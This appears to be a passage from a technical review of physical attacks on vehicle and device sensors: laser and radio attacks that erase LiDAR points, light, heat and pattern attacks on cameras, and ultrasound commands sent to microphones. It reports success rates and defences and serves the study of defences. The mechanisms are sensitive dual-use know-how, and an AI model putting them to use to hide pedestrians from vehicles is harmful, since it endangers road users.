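In the moving test, Cao and colleagues drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 metres away. The attack's success rate was 92.7% for removing at least 90% of the cone's points, 89.1% for at least 95%, and 83.6% for all of them. In another outdoor test, a pedestrian crossed in front of a stationary car, and Autoware did not detect her at all while she was in the affected sector. The attack weakened with distance, up to the 10 metres tested. It also weakened in daylight, possibly because sunlight contains infrared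 at the laser's wavelength.

### Flooding the receiver, with light or radio

Cao and colleagues' method depends on predicting the scan, but newer sensors do not fire on a predictable schedule, and most earlier studies had tested only the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes a high-frequency removal attack that does not need this prediction. The attack sends pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so false pulses keep arriving while the sensor is detecting returns. Each affected measurement then gets an essentially random distance. A detector recognises a car from points that lie together on its surfaces, and the attack scatters those points along the sensor's lines of sight, so no car-shaped group remains. The attack made five cars undetectable.

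*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes a jammed scan as nearly random noise, with too little structure left to recover the original scene. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full recorded light signal, before the sensor reduces it to points. Sato and colleagues think the noise should be easy to recognise, for example by measuring its randomness. Detecting it would show that part of the scan is unreliable, but would not recover a pedestrian's position. The car would have to slow down or use another sensor, and Sato and colleagues call choosing a safe response an open problem.

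Radio energy can also erase points. Jin and colleagues saturated the receiving circuit at some frequencies and triggered the LiDAR's fault protection at others. A LiDAR monitors its own temperature and voltage, and treats points as invalid if the readings are abnormal. Under attack, the VLP-16's temperature reading swung between −200 and 150 degrees Celsius, when it should have been around 40. Gradually weakening the attack signal distinguished the two mechanisms, because points lost to saturation returned gradually, while points lost to a false fault returned all at once.

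This attack hid a car from PointPillars at distances of up to 5.5 metres between the antenna and the LiDAR. At 1 metre, it still worked when the antenna pointed 35 degrees to the side. Against a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h, it hid the target in 87.2% of 500 frames when launched from a car travelling close by, and in 83.5% of 200 frames when launched from the roadside. Jin and colleagues observed some removal on all five sensors they tested, but complete removal on only two.

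Weaker radio interference shifted measured distances by up to about 10 centimetres. When Jin and colleagues added errors of that size to KITTI data, five detectors kept more than 92% of their average precision. Small errors in every point therefore did much less harm than losing all the points on one object.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Newer LiDARs have two features that make these attacks harder. One, timing randomisation, varies the moment at which the sensor fires. If an attacker mispredicts that moment by 100 nanoseconds, the false point lands 15 metres from its intended position, and a wall drawn from such points breaks up. Sato and colleagues conclude that this defeats synchronised injection. That is hard to reconcile with a result from Jin and colleagues, who drew a pedestrian in two sensors, including the RS-16, a spinning sensor that they list as having randomised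 timing. The protection probably depends on how much the timing varies and how well an attacker can follow it.

Random timing does not stop flooding, because flooding does not require the attacker to predict when the sensor will fire. Pulse fingerprinting is more effective. Manufacturers have not published the details, but Sato and colleagues measured two sensors that send a pair of pulses for each point and vary the gap between them. The sensor accepts a return only if its gap matches the one it sent. The original flooding attack had a success rate of 2.1% against a fingerprinting sensor.

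Sato and colleagues suspected that those few successes were accidental matches. If the attacker's pulses are T_A apart and the sensor tolerates an error of T_α in the gap, the chance of a match is ideally

P = min(1, T_α/T_A)

Once the attacker's pulses come closer together than the tolerance, some pair always matches. But a laser that pulses faster gets hotter, and its pulses become too weak to overpower the real echo. The adaptive version of the attack sends its fastest bursts only while the LiDAR is scanning the target, and lets the laser cool during the rest of each scan. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the sensor is pointing.

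Indoors, the adaptive attack removed all the points in a 20-degree sector from the Hesai AT128 and 96% from the Hesai XT32. The original attack removed at most about 20%. Widening the sector to 60 degrees left less time for cooling, and removal fell to 90% on the AT128 and 38% on the XT32. Outdoors, the attack hid a car 12 metres from the XT32 with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. A third fingerprinting sensor, the Livox Mid-360, could be attacked without the adaptive version, so the presence of a fingerprint is weak evidence that it protects the sensor.

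Manufacturers could make the fingerprint more complex by using more pulses per measurement, but this either requires more laser power, which can endanger eyes, or divides the same power among more pulses, which shortens the sensor's range. Manufacturers introduced both features to reduce interference between LiDARs, not to stop attackers. Another LiDAR's pulse can create a false distance just as a forged one can, though without coordination it should produce stray points more often than whole objects.

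Sato and colleagues add that this interference makes it hard for multiple LiDARs to scan the same area, so a car with several LiDARs probably covers each area with only one. An attacker might then need to disturb only one sensor to hide a pedestrian.

### The tests at 60 km/h

Sato and colleagues found no earlier laser attack on a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h. They tested their own on a private road, where a pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane and the attack device stood 10 metres from the pedestrian. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards them four times at each of six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h. The device located the LiDAR by detecting the infrared light that the LiDAR emits, and aimed at it from up to 110 metres away.

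They tested the original flooding attack on the Livox Horizon, a newer sensor that they do not list as having fingerprinting, with its manufacturer's detector. They tested the adaptive attack on the AT128, which has fingerprinting, with Apollo's version of PointPillars as the detector. The table gives the results at 60 km/h and how often each detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: detection without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detection without attack | AT128: attack success |
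|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

The Horizon result is strong evidence. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and almost never found them with it. At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to brake and travels another 8 during a half-second reaction time, so a car that first detects someone at 20 metres will not stop in time. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds. Sato and colleagues estimate that it had to remove at least 95% of the pedestrian's points to defeat this detector completely. By that standard, 89.1% is a better summary of Cao and colleagues' moving-car test than 92.7%,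 although the sensor and target were different.

The AT128 results are harder to interpret at short range. Beyond 50 metres, the detector always detected the pedestrian without the attack and always missed them with it. Between 20 and 30 metres, the attack's success rate was 50%, but the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without the attack. If the success rate counts every miss, the attack had no measurable effect there. In the last 10 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian more often without the attack than with it, which suggests that the samples were small or the conditions differed.

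Sato and colleagues attribute the falling success rate to their device, which often fails to detect the LiDAR's light, and they consider this fixable. For now, the road test shows that the attack defeats a fingerprinting sensor at distances above 30 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h that regained reliable detection at 30 metres would have about 0.6 seconds before it had to brake.

To test whether a missed object would lead to a collision, Sato and colleagues attacked the small Autoware vehicle as it drove towards an inflatable car at 5 km/h. The vehicle hit the car, whereas without the attack it stopped 7 metres short. Like the vehicle in the ghost-wall test, it used the older VLP-32c and the detector that groups neighbouring points. The researchers did not test a self-driving car at high speed, so the evidence that the attack could cause a serious crash consists of detection results at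 60 km/h and a collision at walking pace.

### Aiming, line of sight and untested vehicles

A laser attack needs a clear line of sight to the LiDAR and, at long range, very accurate aim. At 100 metres, an error of 1 degree moves the beam 1.7 metres off target. Sato and colleagues' device followed the car only from side to side, so they assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. A hill or a passing truck could interrupt the beam, and hiding an object requires the attack to keep working over several consecutive frames. Injection doesn't need to last as long, because a brief false obstacle may be enough to trigger braking. Radio attacks need much less precise aim, but Jin and colleagues demonstrated removal only from within a few metres.

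The high-speed tests covered three sensor models, each attacked alone. Neither team tested a commercial self-driving car, which may have other sensors and private safeguards. Before publication, Sato and colleagues informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate the impact.

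## Cameras: light, sound and radio energy that corrupt the image

A camera may still capture a pedestrian who has disappeared from the LiDAR's point cloud. Light passes through the camera's lens and a filter to a sensor, which collects it for a set exposure time and usually reads out the signal row by row. A stabiliser compensates for shaking, and an image signal processor turns the raw readings into the picture that the detector receives. Interference can enter at each of these stages.

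### Lens, filter and exposure

Light from a bright lamp reflects between the surfaces of a lens and produces flares, which are faint secondary images elsewhere in the picture. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Heat is On* that flares in ordinary cameras take the polygonal shape of the aperture, which limits what an attacker can draw with them. Damage to the lens has a more lasting effect. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study scratches as an attack that shifts the distance a model estimates from the image. This attack needs no light source, but someone must touch the camera.

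Strong infrared light can get through the filter behind the lens, and some night cameras have no such filter. The sensor then adds the infrared to its red, green and blue readings, and the detector receives a bright patch that people nearby cannot see. *Invisible Reflections*, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference, used the reflection of an infrared laser to make cameras misread traffic signs. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) also describes attacks on sign recognition. A stronger filter is the obvious remedy, though it would make a night camera less sensitive. According to *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026), infrared attacks require measuring the particular camera first.

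Blinding a camera with strong visible light requires no such preparation. The light saturates the pixels around the lamp's image. Automatic exposure control can make this worse by shortening the exposure for the whole frame in response. A detector may then receive a white patch surrounded by a scene too dark to interpret.

### Row-by-row readout and stripes

Most camera sensors do not capture every row at the same moment. Each row starts its exposure slightly later than the one above it, so a flickering light can illuminate some rows and miss others. If the light flickers at frequency f and successive rows start t_row seconds apart, one bright stripe and one dark stripe together have a height, in rows, of

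H = 1 / (f × t_row)

If a lamp flickers 500 times a second, each cycle lasts 2 milliseconds. A sensor whose rows start 20 microseconds apart starts 100 rows in that time. If the lamp is on for half of each cycle, a very short exposure gives 50 bright rows followed by 50 dark ones. An image of 1,080 rows contains almost 11 of these pairs of stripes. With a lens whose focal length equals 1,200 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 30 metres away covers 68 rows. One dark stripe could hide about three-quarters of the pedestrian if the lamp were the main source of light.

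Longer exposures blur the stripes. With a 5-millisecond exposure, every row catches between 2 and 3 milliseconds of lamplight. At exactly 4 milliseconds, or two full cycles, every row catches the same amount and the stripes disappear. Daylight shortens the exposure, which sharpens the stripes, but it also makes the lamp's contribution smaller.

The stripes also move. At 30 frames a second, the lamp completes 16⅔ cycles between frames, so the pattern shifts by a third of its height each frame and returns to its starting position every third frame. The pedestrian would be dark in some frames and lit in others, and a tracker might still follow them through the dark ones. An attacker can hold the stripes still by matching the flicker to the frame rate. Domeke and colleagues cite attacks that have used such timing to mislead a model with stripes, erase objects and forge traffic-light signals.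 The attacker must know the particular camera and, for some of these attacks, stay synchronised with it.

### Sound in the stabiliser, radio energy in the data

A camera's image stabiliser measures movement with a small motion sensor and shifts the image to compensate. Sound at the right pitch can make that sensor vibrate and register movement when the camera is still. *Poltergeist* (Ji et al., 2021) exploited this effect. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, the needless correction blurred the image and degraded perception.

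The size of the blur depends on the false motion and the exposure time. If the sensor falsely reports a rotation of 0.5 radians per second during a 20-millisecond exposure, full compensation moves the image by 0.01 radians, or 12 pixels with the lens in the example above. A pedestrian half a metre wide at 30 metres covers only 20 pixels, so stabilisation would smear her otherwise sharp outline across more than half her width.

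Radio energy can enter through the wires that carry image data and corrupt readings the sensor has already produced. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attack Against Infrared Thermal Imaging Sensor* (2022), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues interrupted a thermal camera's data and introduced errors into it. The detector then receives damaged frames or none. A checksum on the digital link could expose damage on that link, but it cannot recover the picture.

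### Flashes that upset the merging of exposures

A night scene can contain both headlights and a pedestrian thousands of times darker. Many cameras handle this with temporal high dynamic range (HDR), which merges several exposures of different lengths into one image. In one sensor design cited by Domeke and colleagues, the exposures last about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The shortest preserves detail in the headlights, and the longest collects enough light to show the pedestrian.

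Merging assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout the sequence. Under constant light, dividing each reading by its exposure time gives roughly the same scene brightness every time, apart from pixels that are saturated or too dark. Domeke and colleagues break this assumption with an attack they call FLASH, which shines pulsed light at the camera. The light added to exposure b is proportional to

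Q_b = E ∫ p(t) dt, taken over the interval in which exposure b collects light

where E is the strength of the flash at the camera and p(t) describes the pulses, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). The attack works when Q_b differs enough between exposures. It does not require exact synchronisation, since a long exposure is likely to catch more of the pulses than a short one.

Added light can darken a picture. A plausible explanation is that the pulses saturate the long exposure and the camera discards it, leaving only short exposures with almost no light from the dark parts of the scene. Manufacturers keep the software that merges exposures private, so Domeke and colleagues could measure only the final image.

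The researchers tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with the light source 2 metres away. For comparison, they repeated each test with steady light of the same measured brightness and with light that flashed at random frequencies. The table shows how many frames were at least 50% darker under FLASH than under each comparison light.

| Camera | Darker than under steady light | Darker than under random flashing | Main effect |
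|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 25.1% | Intermittent dark frames |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Dark frames |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 19.7% | Some dark frames, but brighter overall |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no HDR merging) | 27.0% | 30.3% | Mixed |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than under steady light |
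| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter |

These percentages overstate the darkening. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH. A frame with no added light would have been 84% darker than the steady-light recording. A "dark" frame may look much like the scene before the attack, and some may have caught little of the pulsed light.

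The Wyze camera's behaviour is better evidence that timing matters. It switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does in poor visibility, in all 10 FLASH trials and in none of the 20 trials with steady or random light. It is less clear that merging always causes the dark frames, because the Raspberry Pi HQ camera took single exposures and still produced many of them, although few were more than 80% darker.

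Range and ambient light limit the attack. In simulation, it weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 40 km/h covers in 0.9 seconds. Simulated daylight kept the change in brightness below about 8% even at close range. On the iPhone, median brightness changed by 60 levels in darkness but by only 6 at 27 lux, roughly the light on a well-lit street.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot, in a parked car with the light source 3 metres ahead. With an object in front of the car, OpenPilot normally displayed a red blocked path, but under FLASH it displayed no path. The image region containing a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and its contrast with the background fell by as much as 91%. The region containing a pedestrian became brighter and her measured contrast rose, although glare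 and a dark horizontal band obscured other parts of the road.

Row-by-row readout would produce such a band under pulsed light, so HDR merging may not be the only cause. The lamp was off in the comparison trials, so they don't show whether the effect came from the lamp's timing or from having any bright light 3 metres from the lens. The experiment also did not measure whether OpenPilot's detector missed the objects.

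The proposed defence checks the exposures before merging and rejects one whose brightness is abnormal. In 756 simulated night cases, it rejected the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. Median error in the brightness of the merged image fell from 60% to 13%. However, the researchers corrupted only the longest of three exposures in every case, and the defence was designed to remove at most one. The unoptimised prototype added 109 milliseconds per image, which is more than three frames at 30 frames a second. Domeke and colleagues also suggest varying the capture times at random, but did not test this. Sensors that record bright and dark detail simultaneously avoid the gap between exposures, so FLASH should not work on them without changes.

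### Thermal cameras and hot objects

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. It works in complete darkness, and companies including Zoox and Nuro have added thermal cameras to their vehicles. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that a hot object in view can corrupt the image at the lens, during calibration and during contrast adjustment. Although the heat is a real part of the scene, it counts as interference here because the camera's optics and processing carry its effect to other pixels or later frames.

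At the lens, the hot object produces a flare on the opposite side of the image's centre. If the centre is at (x_o, y_o) and the hot object at (x_s, y_s), the flare appears at

(x_g, y_g) = (2x_o − x_s, 2y_o − y_s)

In an image 640 pixels wide and 512 high, a source at (100, 300) therefore creates a flare at (540, 212). This flare keeps the shape of the source, unlike flares in an ordinary camera, so a person-shaped source creates an upside-down, person-shaped flare.

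Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested the resulting images on three neural detectors, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, which they had trained further on thermal images. With a stationary camera 2 metres from the source, all three classified the flare as a pedestrian every time. When the camera approached at 2.5 km/h, the attack succeeded 28% of the time against YOLOv5, 24% against YOLOv8 and 76% against Faster R-CNN. The flare moves as the camera moves, so an attacker would have to keep adjusting the source.

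Calibration allows a false object to outlast the attack. A thermal sensor's readings drift as it warms and cools, so the camera periodically calculates a correction for each pixel, usually every 2 to 5 minutes. It uses a weighted average:

I_t = ωI_new + (1 − ω)I_(t−1)

One camera had a measured weight of about 0.2, so a pixel's average moves 20% of the way towards a new value at each step and 89% of the way after ten steps. If a hot object stays in view during calibration, the camera treats part of the object's heat as drift. After the object leaves, the camera keeps subtracting that heat, which leaves a dark imprint of the object's shape until the next calibration.

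When the heat source was person-shaped, the detectors classified its imprint as a pedestrian. In a car driving 500 metres at 40 km/h, the success rate was at least 92% for the InfiRay T2S camera, 84% for the FPV XK-C130 and 55% for the FLIR Boson. But to create the imprint, the source had to be half a metre from the first two cameras or 3 metres from the Boson. Getting that close is most realistic when a vehicle has stopped, for example at a traffic light.

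The third weakness can hide a real pedestrian. A thermal camera has to convert a wide range of raw values into 256 grey levels. Many use plateau equalisation, which limits how much of the grey scale the most common values receive, leaving more for details elsewhere. If no value is common enough to exceed the limit, the method does nothing special and the conversion becomes a simple linear one:

I_eq = α × 255 × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

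Here α is a constant, and I_min and I_max are the raw values of the coldest and hottest points in the image. Suppose the raw values run from 6,500 to 7,500, with a pedestrian at 7,250 in front of a wall at 7,000. Leaving out α, the pedestrian is at 75% of the grey scale and the wall at 50%. A hot object that raises the maximum to 16,000 moves the pedestrian to 8% and the wall to 5%, so the two look almost the same. Because I_max is taken over the whole image, a hot object anywhere in view has this effect.

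The pedestrian's measured brightness fell by 91% when the heat source was 2 metres from the camera and by 50% when it was 20 metres away. Bhupathiraju and colleagues then had a pedestrian cross 5 to 12 metres in front of a stationary camera. Without the heat source, each detector found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time. With it, no detector found the pedestrian in images from the T2S or Boson. The XK-C130, which uses a private equalisation method, did somewhat better, and Faster R-CNN still found the pedestrian in 26% to 46% of its night images.

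The attack also worked from a car approaching from 50 metres away at 40 km/h. All three detectors missed the pedestrian in every Boson image. Their miss rates were 93% to 100% with the T2S and 43% to 78% with the XK-C130.

How often this would happen on the road depends on the scene and the camera's settings. In the stationary test, the researchers set the Boson's plateau limit high enough to make the conversion linear. They also checked recorded datasets to see how often scenes would naturally make it linear. With a limit of 2,500, between 19% and 61% of images did, depending on the dataset. With a limit of 3,500, the range was 32% to 70%. The Boson results are therefore strong evidence of what happens once the conversion is linear, but they don't show that every scene makes it linear.

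Adding an ordinary camera gave incomplete protection. Two models that combine colour and thermal images started with an average precision of at least 94 for pedestrians. It fell by 31 points in one and 80 in the other, even though the colour images were unchanged. (The paper's abstract gives the loss for fusion models as 45%.)

Each of the three weaknesses has a proposed fix.

- For equalisation, the camera excludes the sharp spike of very hot pixels before setting the grey scale. With the heat source beside a pedestrian, Faster R-CNN then found the pedestrian in 96% of images at 20 metres, 98% at 15 metres and all of them at 10 and 5 metres.
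- For calibration, the camera stops updating any pixel whose correction has risen for too many consecutive frames. This suppressed the imprint. A pedestrian who stood in view for 5 minutes triggered the pause for only 3.6 seconds, and the detector still reported the person with 92% confidence.
- For lens flares, the camera dims the pixels directly opposite any very hot region. This removed every flare in the test.

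The equalisation fix looks the most convincing, because the researchers measured detection at several distances and checked 565 images with natural heat sources for distortion. The flare fix could also dim a real pedestrian standing where the flare would appear. The tests showed that people are not hot enough to trigger the dimming, but this leaves open whether a person opposite a hot exhaust would be dimmed. None of the tests used an attacker who knew about the fixes and tried to avoid them.

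### Two cameras and one cue for depth

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side. The same object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and this difference, the disparity d, gives its distance:

Z = fB / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the cameras. With f = 1,200 and B = 0.3 metres, a car 12 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. The calculation is simple once the software has found which point in the right image corresponds to a point in the left. An attacker can interfere with that matching step.

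*DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that shines light from two projectors at a pair of cameras. Each light appears in both images, and under the right conditions the software pairs the right-hand light in one image with the left-hand light in the other. The two lines of sight cross in front of the projectors, so the software calculates a false object there. If the cameras are a distance B apart, and the projectors are s apart and D away, the false object's distance is DB / (B + s). For cameras 0.3 metres apart, projectors 0.6 metres apart and 9 metres away would appear as an object 3 metres away. *DoubleStar* demonstrated a false near object with the projectors 9 metres away. Other pairings place the false object farther away, where it blends into the background.

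A repeated pattern creates the same kind of mistake without shining light into the lens. The software looks for the disparity with the lowest matching cost C, a measure of how different two image patches are. *DepthVanish* (2025) gives the problem in one line. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then for pixel x and any whole number n,

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

Suppose the car 12 metres away has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image. The correct disparity is 30 pixels, but disparities of 20 and 40 pixels, which would put the car at 18 and 9 metres, match almost equally well.

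Both cameras record such a pattern correctly, so this is an altered scene and not an attack on the sensor. It still shows the weakness of relying on a single cue for depth, because two working cameras can produce a wrong distance without the matching calculation revealing the error. The car's apparent size or a LiDAR measurement could reveal it, since neither depends on matching stripes.

A team led by Sara Rampazzi, who also worked on the thermal-camera study, tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and trained models for this weakness and found it in all of them, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, part of the vehicle seemed close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Ordinary objects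 such as a striped fence can cause the same error. The university's account gives no distances, model names or success rates, so it is evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is. The team will present the study at the ACM CCS security conference in November.

Other experiments suggest that the details of the pattern matter, and that a model can resist plain stripes but still be vulnerable to a pattern designed for it. *DepthVanish* found that a simple repeated pattern on a small patch hardly affected one prediction. The model estimated 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7, perhaps because the surroundings helped it find the correct match. *DepthVanish* therefore optimises the intervals in the pattern instead of simply repeating it. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) nevertheless lists repeated blocks among the three most damaging types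 of pattern, and reports testing them with a real ground vehicle whose cameras were 0.3 metres apart. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole object in a computed texture that makes it merge into the background in the depth estimate.

The Florida team developed separate defences for the two kinds of software. For conventional algorithms, it added a check that recognises repetition and prevents them from choosing a wrong match. For trained models, it changed the model itself instead of only adding more examples of difficult patterns to the training data. The team tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the university does not report how much they reduced the error.

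## Microphones and radio receivers

When glare washes out part of a camera image, the rest of the picture may still be usable. A microphone gives a speech recogniser only one stream of pressure readings, and every other sound in the room adds to it:

x(t) = s(t) + n(t)

where s is the speech and n is everything else. A radio receiver tuned to one band is in the same position. The trained model has to separate the two parts using what it learned about speech, or about radio signals, in training.

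### Speech recognition in noise

Researchers score speech recognisers by word error rate (WER), which compares the output with a correct transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words, and N is the number of words spoken. WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on added words.

For *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free room, then simulated how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms with background noise, at an average of about 4 metres from the microphone. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for the 15 leading open models. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, speech and noise are equally strong.

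| Condition | Mean WER | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

Noise explains only part of the rise, because the simulated rooms also add echoes, which the first row lacks. The simulation looks accurate, at least for one site, an office where the team also had measured acoustics. Mean WER there was 29.0% with the measured echoes and 27.7% with simulated ones.

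The benchmark leaves out commercial services that run only on their owners' servers, because testing them would require giving those owners the secret recordings. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation systems, including commercial ones, on speech with several people talking in the background. WER ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, and the errors were mostly missing words. Google's Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds on 67 of 100 clips and had a WER of 40.3% on the rest, so its overall score mainly reflects the unanswered clips.

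The kind of noise matters as much as its strength. *Oído* (2026), a paper about speech recognition on a very cheap chip, mixed the same 300 utterances with different sounds. The smallest English version of Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, had a word error rate (WER) of 5.6% on clean speech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, its WER was 5.9% in car noise, 12.3% in a cafeteria and 35.9% in babble (four people talking at once). Every other model tested also did best in car noise and worst in babble, though all of the models were small.

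Part of the gap probably comes from frequency, since most of a car's noise is a rumble below the range that carries most consonants, but that can't be the full explanation. *Noise-Aware Lombard Speech Synthesis via Flow-GRPO for Intelligibility Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger recognisers on synthetic speech with four kinds of noise. Babble raised WER most and white noise least, even though white noise covers the whole speech range. White noise sounds the same from moment to moment, so a network can learn to discount it, but a competing voice has the same features that the network uses to recognise the wanted one.

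A speech recogniser may process a competing voice correctly but attribute it to the wrong person, much as a radar can mistake another car's matching chirp for an echo. In *MS-Bench* (2026), systems assigned 71% to 93% of overlapping speech to some speaker, but only 31% to 63% to the right one. *MSI-Bench* (2026) tested whether three voice models could report a fact that someone had mentioned in the background. As the background voice became fainter, from 8 dB to −8 dB, the share of answers that gave the louder speaker's fact instead rose from 6.9% to 18.4%.

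*RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four standard denoising methods as a defence for large audio models and found that the distortions left by denoising frequently did more harm than the noise. The paper also tested speech mixed with one to four recorded sounds. The word error rate of Qwen3-Omni, one of the best models on clean speech, rose from 1.7% with no added sounds to 5.7% with one and 557% with four. The paper describes matching each sound to the energy of the speech but also fixes the scaling factor at 1, so the exact noise levels are uncertain.

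### Fluent text that nobody spoke

A word error rate (WER) of 557% means the model produced several invented words for every word spoken. Saini and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their noisiest condition, where two small Whisper models reached 117% and 137%. The models repeated phrases or made up whole sentences when there was little or no speech.

The cause lies in how these recognisers produce text. A decoder chooses one word (or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a transcript w given the audio x is

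P(w | x) = ∏ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, x)

The decoder chooses each word based on the audio and the words it has already chosen. If the audio carries little information, those earlier words dominate, and the decoder works like a text predictor. Its output is fluent because fluency comes from learned language patterns, which microphone noise does not affect. Repetition can also sustain itself, since a phrase that has just appeared twice is more likely to appear again. Some other recognisers instead label each short slice of sound and can label it "blank", which gives them a more direct way to output nothing.

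Whisper's behaviour on recordings without speech supports this account. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper invents the same phrases often enough to compile a list of common ones. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that, in that study's tests, the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, often phrases typical of subtitles. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), two newer models also produced text for noise-only files, Qwen3-ASR for 25.2% of them and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model, trained to recognise uncertain signals, did so for 4.5%, although the researchers assembled the test files themselves.

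These rates are for audio with no speech at all, and they are much lower for ordinary recordings. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example by describing violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, as many people with aphasia do.

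A separate voice detector could stop noise from reaching the recogniser, but detectors make mistakes too. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that Silero, a common detector, was right on only 61% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds. *Calm-Whisper* therefore retrained the recogniser's attention heads that were most responsible for inventing text from non-speech audio. This cut the invented text by over 80% without making speech recognition worse.

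Total word error rate doesn't distinguish omitted words from invented ones. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) found that Whisper models omitted the fewest words but added the most when noise was strong. Added words are probably worse for someone who relies on the transcript, because omissions are easier to notice.

### Lip reading as a second channel

A camera pointed at the speaker's mouth gives the recogniser a channel that sound can't mask. In *VSRo-200* (2026), a study of Romanian speech, lip reading alone had a WER of 47.8% at every noise level, while audio alone passed 90% in heavy babble. The combined system weights each channel by how certain its predictions are. It measures the entropy of the audio model's predictions,

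H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next piece of text. When noise spreads the probability over many candidates, H rises and the lips get more weight. This rule works for audio that has become ambiguous. It could fail with a clear competing voice, which may give a confident prediction of the wrong words.

On prepared talks, the gains can be large. The system in *Robust LLM-based Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with Sparse Modality Alignment* (2026) had a word error rate (WER) of 0.75% in quiet, 1.7% at 0 dB and 12.9% at −10 dB. The best earlier system had a WER of 25.8% at −10 dB. Competing voices remain the hardest case, even with video. At −10 dB, *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) reports WERs of 2.6% to 7.8% in music or environmental noise and 26.3% to 40.9% in babble.

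Everyday conversation is even harder to recognise. *Candor-LR* (2026) took a model trained without noise and tested it on recordings with babble added at 10 dB. The word error rate (WER) was 8.39% on prepared talks and 34.60% on conversations between two people. Models trained with noise learned to rely more on the lips, which is an example of training for a missing or damaged channel.

A noisy channel can also make a combined model less accurate than the good channel alone. In *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation* (2026), the combined model beat audio alone throughout, but it did slightly worse than video alone in babble noise at signal-to-noise ratios below −3 dB. Ideally, it would have ignored the audio at those ratios.

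### Commands sent by ultrasound and laser

Noise makes a recogniser mishear what people say. In 2017, two teams showed how to make one hear commands that nobody nearby could. *DolphinAttack* (2017) carried a voice signal on ultrasound, above the range of human hearing. A microphone's circuit has a low-pass filter that should remove ultrasound, but the microphone and amplifier come before it, and neither responds in exact proportion to its input. To a good approximation, their output is

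y = a₁s + a₂s²

where s is the incoming sound and a₂ is small. Let the attacker's signal be s = (1 + m) cos(2πf_c t), with m the voice signal and f_c an ultrasonic frequency. The squared term is then

a₂s² = (a₂/2)(1 + 2m + m²)(1 + cos(4πf_c t))

Multiplying out gives the term a₂m, a copy of the voice at its ordinary audible frequencies. The filter removes everything still ultrasonic and passes this copy to the recogniser.

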